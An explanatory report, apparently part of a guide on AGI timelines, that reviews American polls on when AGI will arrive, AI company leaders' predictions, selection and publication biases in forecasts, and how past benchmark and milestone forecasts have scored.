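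Company leaders also have a financial incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon, since doing so helps them raise money and hire. But they see unreleased models before anyone else does, so 80,000 Hours advises against ignoring them. Incentives cannot explain every early forecast, however. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wants developers to pause, said AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems in six to twelve months.

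Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far automated research would advance AI in other kinds of work. LEAP's experts expect about twenty years between reliable programming and AGI, whereas the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to close most of that gap quickly. The 2023 AI Impacts survey may help explain why many researchers doubt this. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Research effort is the input that AI multiplies in feedback models. But the answers were fairly even across all five inputs, and so many people chose exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues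 suspect some had misunderstood the question.

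## What the public expects and where its dates come from

Americans usually give pollsters earlier dates for AGI than AI researchers do, though they can be more cautious than researchers when asked about a particular task.

### Polls that ask for a date

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked American adults about "high-level machine intelligence". They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, and did not mention cost. According to AI Impacts, they matched 2,387 online responses down to a sample of 2,000. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 GovAI report, gives the median estimate of the chance that such machines would exist as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by the method AI Impacts uses, the probability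 reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

Those researchers were asked about a harder test, in which machines had to beat people at every task. GovAI doubts that this explains a gap of 35 years. It cites a 2017 pilot that, it says, used the researchers' definition and still got early dates from the public. Zhang repeated this point in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. But the chapter reprints the pilot's question, which was about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is a much easier test than the researchers' one, so the pilot does not show whether the difference in definitions explains the gap.

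A study by the AI researcher Toby Walsh is better evidence that the gap is real. The median expert gave even odds by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. But the non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, and people who choose to read about AI may expect more of it than others.

The form of the question does not explain the public's early date either. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities for fixed years, and AI researchers gave later dates when asked that way. But this form may have affected the date in another way, because people who have no idea often answer "fifty-fifty". If enough of them say that about the next ten years, the combined date will be about ten years away, whatever technology they are asked about.

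In its 2023 AIMS surveys, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, instead asked for a number of years, with a question that began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" (*Public opinion on AI safety*). The surveys covered 1,169 American adults in the spring and another 1,099 in the summer. The institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports medians of two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. At the end of 2023, Metaculus's forecast put AGI nine years away.

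The Sentience Institute did not define the terms for respondents. It suggests that people expect AI to become general first and reach human level soon afterwards. But it seems at least as likely that many respondents had never heard the term AGI and were guessing its meaning from the words.

In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The poll defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, including original research and multi-year business plans. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years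 and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The article calls the first figure a majority, but it is just under half.

The descriptions respondents read before giving any date may have led them to give earlier ones. In the text reprinted in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), they read that several large companies were actively working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Even after reading this, few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The answer options included "already exists", so the 49% who expected expert-level AI within two years probably includes people who thought it already existed.

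People express more doubt when the question is worded differently. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults three weeks later, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). In the same poll, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a person can, so at least a quarter of the sample must have rated both outcomes likely. The two answers are compatible if AI stops exactly at the human level, but a simpler explanation is that people without a settled view tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

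### Polls about the pace of AI

Many more polls ask whether AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said so in an AP-NORC poll that October, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. YouGov's *More expect AI to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that 65% said AI was developing too fast in early summer.

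These figures measure what people want, not when they expect AGI. Someone who expects it in 2070 can still think that AI is already moving too fast for schools or the job market. A March finding in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to a forecast, with a slight majority saying that AI was developing faster than they had expected. But the question doesn't show what they had expected or what they expect now.

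Even the trend in these answers is uncertain. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said "too fast", but 19% were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share was about 60%, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll and 74% in YouGov's.

### Early dates for AGI, late dates for tasks

Besides experts and superforecasters, LEAP includes members of the public. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success. It also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. If h is the answer to the second question, in hours, and a group's median date for eight hours is y years after the end of 2026, its answers imply a doubling time of

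y / log2(8/h)

| Group | Task length at end of 2026 | Eight hours reached by | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |

The groups almost agree about 2026, but their later forecasts differ by up to nine years. The best measured figure when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours, so the public expected it to double in about eight months and then take eleven years for less than one and a half more doublings. Such an abrupt slowdown would be hard to explain. More likely, everyone used the latest measurement as a guide for 2026, and the public had no similar guide for the eight-hour question. The public's estimate for the end of the year was already too low before the survey closed, because on May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview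 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A machine that can do almost all economically relevant work can also do a day's programming, so it should be no more likely to arrive by any given year than AI that can do a day's programming. Yet the public surveyed in 2018 gave better than even odds that the more capable machine would arrive by 2028, while LEAP's members of the public give even odds of the programming AI only by 2037. Different people answered the two surveys, eight years apart, and LEAP's respondents have practice at forecasting, so the comparison does not prove that any one person is inconsistent. But three things could easily lead one person to give both answers.

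One reason the public expects AGI soon may be that it sets a low bar for it. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens to compare AI's thinking with that of the average person. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that 33% said AI was better, 25% said it was about the same and 29% said it was worse. So 58% thought AI already matched or exceeded the average person, and by that standard a date two years away for AGI looks almost conservative.

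Concrete questions also remind people of AI's failures. The phrases "eight hours" and "80% success" can make people think of a chatbot that lost track of a conversation or invented a fact, which "human-level AI" does not. In an older poll, *Which tasks will AI do better than human professionals?*, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would outperform professionals at each of 30 tasks within ten years. Translation ranked highest, and only 55% expected AI to outperform professionals at it. AI researchers' answers shifted in a similar way when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks.

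Most people don't know how long software tasks take or why the length matters. A programmer knows that an eight-hour task is an ordinary day's work, but to others, eight hours of continuous work by a machine may sound close to the limit of what is possible.

### What company leaders have said

The best-known early dates come from the heads of AI companies, who rarely mean the same thing by them.

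| Leader | Date of statement | Target | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably 2025, or within two years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly "as early as 2026" |
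| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | AI with all the complicated capabilities of people | In five to ten years |

Musk was speaking in an interview on X and Hassabis at a press briefing in London. Altman's phrase comes from his essay *The Intelligence Age*. Two thousand days from its publication is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is the early end of a range, and he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI, the term he prefers to AGI, could also take much longer. Neither he nor Altman gave a probability. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, some laboratory leaders were forecasting AGI in one to four years.

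Headlines tend to report only the early end of the range of predicted dates. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* covers an analysis of some 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023. According to the article's summary, scientists generally expect AGI before 2040, a much less striking date than the one in the title.

### What shapes the public's dates

Company leaders cannot be the main source of the public's early dates. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave theirs in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT and more than five before any statement in the table. Recent statements and chatbots could at most have led people to expect AGI sooner than they already did. The later polls give shorter waits, but they use different wording, so even this effect is uncertain.

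Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Their dates can spread despite this distrust. Bryson Gillette's respondents got their information about AI mostly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, and readers may remember "AGI by 2026" but forget who said it.

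*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that public debate amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists. It also cites research on other technologies showing that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. This may help explain the public's confidence, since doubts that are obvious to researchers seldom appear in the news.

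Fiction is another plausible influence. Films had shown thinking machines for decades before 2018, usually without explaining how anyone built them. The Sentience Institute lists science fiction and mass media among the things that shape public opinion on AI, but it did not measure their effect.

In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Using AI may have impressed them, or they may use it more because it already impressed them. Technical training appears to lower expectations slightly. In 2018, respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median probability of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068, compared with 54% and 88% for everyone else, although only 195 people had such degrees.

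None of these pollsters asked people where their dates came from or tested whether a source could change them, so claims that films or Sam Altman gave the public its dates are guesses. Researchers could test a source's influence by showing a random third of a sample a chief executive's prediction, another third a sceptic's, and the rest neither, then asking everyone for a date. Repeating the question a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

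The polls on dates are also all American, and expectations vary between countries. In Ipsos data for 30 countries, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Ipsos was asking about AI's impact, but the result suggests that the dates Americans give may be a poor guide to what people in other countries expect.

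### Electricity bills and data centers

The public thinks about the cost of AI mainly as a cost to households. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs over ten years, while 14% expected a positive one. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% in late winter to 61% in early summer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% were opposed. Their main reasons were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026).

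Pollsters have not asked whether a shortage of power would delay AGI, but there is a hint in the Annenberg surveys that people seem to treat data centers as a local nuisance and AI's future as a separate question. Almost all of the respondents took part in both rounds. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points between them, while the share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years hardly moved, from 42% to 39%. Heavy and light users of AI were equally opposed to a local data center, at 60% each.

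The disputes may therefore affect when AGI arrives more than when the public expects it. If local opposition slows construction, training compute grows more slowly, whatever the opponents believe about AGI.

### How forecasts affect investment and policy

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can affect when it does. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting models based on compute increasingly shape expectations and investment. Investors who expect AGI early pay for more chips, which makes an early arrival more likely, but voters or legislators who expect it early may demand rules that delay it.

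A one-time doubling of a company's compute through new investment adds 0.30 orders of magnitude. If effective compute is already growing by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, that brings AGI forward by only a little over three months. Losing investors' confidence would matter far more, because the fast growth depends on ever larger spending. In the earlier example, a slowdown from 2030 delayed the 75% date by five years.

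Policy could have an effect of similar size, since a two-year halt in training larger models might delay AGI by up to two years. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The Sentience Institute argues that lawmakers should expect more support for AI legislation if people think AGI is less than five years away, which is plausible but untested. Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI's current abilities were both more likely to expect expert-level AI and more likely to favor strong regulation, but this does not show that expecting expert-level AI makes people favor regulation.

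Because forecasts have these effects, campaign groups and critics have reasons to skew them, as company leaders do. An early date helps a campaign group argue that regulation is urgent, and the Future of Life Institute publicized its poll for that purpose. A critic known for calling AI overhyped has a reason to prefer late dates. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake.

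Company leaders have access to unreleased systems, which is a good reason to listen to them about the near future. But seeing systems some months early helps little in predicting whether AI will master law or management by 2035, so their forecasts for next year deserve more weight than their forecasts for the next decade. Financial motives also don't explain some of their recent behavior well. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China.

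Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Independence makes forecasting harder because much of the best evidence is inside those organizations, as it was for METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

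## How past forecasts have scored

AGI has not arrived, so the only AGI forecasts that can be scored are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were too early. Forecasts of smaller achievements, such as a given mark on a mathematics test, can miss in either direction, but since 2022 most have been too late.

### The first collection of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them implied a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year of 50% probability if the forecaster gave one, and the median answer from a survey of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker AI or a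 superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

Some of this coding was guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that a prediction of AI in about a century and a prediction of AI within about a century could be dated fifty years apart, because the second can be read as a range, although both speakers probably meant much the same thing.

About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern looked similar for the 62 predictions labeled "expert" (34% in that range), the 33 labeled "non-expert" (39%) and the 15 that had already failed. They concluded that expertise added nothing and that newer forecasts probably shared the faults of the old ones.

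The comparison with failed predictions is weak because only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which skews the failed group towards short waits. Armstrong's earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, counters this by noting that before the 1990s, nobody in the collection had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. But the post also explains that early doubters tended to call AI impossible, which gave Armstrong no date to record, so the collection leaves out many of the period's sceptics.

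The comparison between experts and non-experts was simply a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had one for the kind of reasoning behind each prediction, and exactly 62 entries had the label "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's judgment with no further argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown:

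| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ greatly, although each is small. The cluster comes mainly from futurists and people who work on AGI. That doesn't show who is right, since AGI researchers may know more than others or may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was close.

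### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetime?

In 2007 the magazine editor Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which states that people expect a life-changing technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. For AGI, that timing is appealing because a superintelligent machine might cure aging.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) put AGI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between expected death and predicted AGI were spread evenly over thirty years on each side, about 17% would fall in that window by chance, so 22% is little evidence of wishful thinking.

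AI Impacts tested the law in another way. If it held, older people would predict shorter waits, because they have less time left to live. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

### Why early dates get published

AI Impacts cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that were not about general AI, which left 65 entries after a few additions. It then compared the median dates in public statements with those in surveys of similar people:

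| Survey | Public statements by similar people | Survey median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Interviews with AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 conference | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge's survey, mostly non-specialists | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

Forecasts in three other surveys matched those in the public statements, though the comparison was rough. AI Impacts put the overall difference between surveys and statements at around a decade or a little less. The true difference may be larger, because survey respondents usually give the year in which AI becomes more likely than not, while someone who says publicly that AI will exist by 2060 may think it has even odds of existing by 2040.

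This is selection bias, which arises when the people whose views get recorded differ from the rest. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several ways it can happen. People write books to say something surprising, and those who expect AGI in ten years feel more urgency than those who expect it in a hundred. The subject of a book can also filter out late dates. Suppose ten authors write about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five have no reason to. The median of the published dates is then in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

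Surveys suffer less from publication bias because people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and anonymous answers don't win anyone attention. But surveys of specialists are still biased by who becomes a specialist. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* guesses that this bias makes the median forecast about two decades earlier, a larger shift than publication bias causes.

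### The 2022 tournament

Recent scores mostly show the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved from the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. Four of them concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
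|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave this combination of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models drove all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The ratio therefore overstates the evidence for the experts, which would be overwhelming if the questions were unrelated.

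The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

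Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

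### Benchmarks since 2025

Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to AGI timelines, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and scored his own and others' forecasts in October 2026. He had expected faster progress than most panelists did, but AI advanced even faster than he predicted.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
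| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most panelists) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd did not expect scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. For LiveCodeBench Pro, three quarters of superforecasters predicted a score of at most 60% in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

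Todd blames two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, but test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. On such a curve, the odds, p/(1 − p), grow at a steady rate.

FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and about 40% at the end of 2025. Adding points at the same pace for nine more months gives about 69%. The odds, however, rose from 0.02 to 0.67, or roughly 33-fold in a year, and nine more months of that growth gives

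0.67 × 33^0.75 ≈ 9.2

which is a score of about 90%, close to the actual 94%. Two points are a flimsy basis for a trend, and hindsight helped to choose the curve, but a forecaster could have done this calculation in January 2026.

Not everyone was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly newsletter readers and followers of the AI Digest, who had forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025:

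| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped those who responded later. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's 24% score on FrontierMath already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for a year later.

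### Famous open problems

The largest miss was in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by around 2054. AI solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, 21 months after the survey.

A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. Todd gave an explicit 7% chance of success by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the success. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

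In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as an example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished "grind", which is progress from accumulated work and money, from insight. Project managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a great problem. AI has since made part of the work that required insight more like grind, because researchers can now run a model on thousands of problems.

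### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of American radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Those figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about his claim that AI would read scans better, since hospitals can need more radiologists even when software reads some images well.

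The same site marks three predictions by company leaders as missed. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five are far too few to estimate a success rate.

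Todd judges the leaders' forecasts less harshly. He thinks anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well, and better than someone who followed superforecasters or academics. This rule suits near-term claims about products the companies were already building, but nobody has tested it on their dates for AGI.

*AI 2027* also ran ahead of events, though not by much. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who include two of its authors, estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in their scenario. If that pace held, something the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would take

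24 / 0.9 ≈ 27 months to 24 / 0.7 ≈ 34 months

and so would arrive between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. Revenue did better than the scenario. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The authors were grading their own work, but Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Three months later they were surprised in the other direction, when METR's findings at Anthropic outran their model.

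### When the error changes direction

The same forecasters can underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate their effects. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for this pattern in 69 resolved questions. For each question, Metaculus had a combined forecast, a curve F(x) giving the probability that the outcome would be no higher than x. If the actual outcome was a, then F(a) = 0.9 means that the forecasters had given a 90% chance to that outcome or a lower one. Across many questions, the values of F(a) spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are unbiased, and cluster near 1 if the forecasts are too low.

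Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors canceled out, so the values for all the questions together were spread evenly enough to suggest no bias. Forecasters also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

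Prieto doubted that all of these measures were relevant. One of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was $6.4 billion, but even with the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed, it would have risen to only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

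Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Revenue is evidence against the claim about usefulness, while jobs and economic growth support it. Todd and most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on jobs or growth by now. Both results are possible because $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world economy, so AI companies' sales can be twice the forecast without a noticeable change in GDP.

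### What milestone scores reveal about AGI dates

Part of forecasters' apparent shift from too optimistic to too pessimistic comes from which forecasts can be scored. A date for AGI that is too early is proved wrong when the year passes, but one that is too late can't be proved wrong until AGI exists. Until then, a record of AGI dates can show only excessive optimism, whichever way the forecasters leaned. Researchers' 2016 forecasts for narrower milestones looked much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked them in 2023 and praised their accuracy. One of the few clear failures was the video game Angry Birds, at which researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people by 2023.

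Forecasters' scores on milestones have not yet shown whose AGI dates to trust, though they still might. Among Epoch AI's respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk this century.

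People who expect AGI at very different times can make similar forecasts of benchmark scores. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about what a high score implies about how close AGI is. No benchmark result can settle that disagreement, even if one of them predicts it accurately.

When a milestone forecast turns out wrong, forecasters should still change their AGI date, but how far depends on why the forecast was wrong. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, about four years away, and AGI roughly twenty years after that. If AI manages those tasks in 2027 instead, an expert who thinks only that programming was easier than expected would keep the twenty-year gap and move AGI from 2050 to 2047. An expert who concludes that all AI progress takes a quarter of the time they had assumed would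 also cut the gap to five years, which puts AGI in 2032.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
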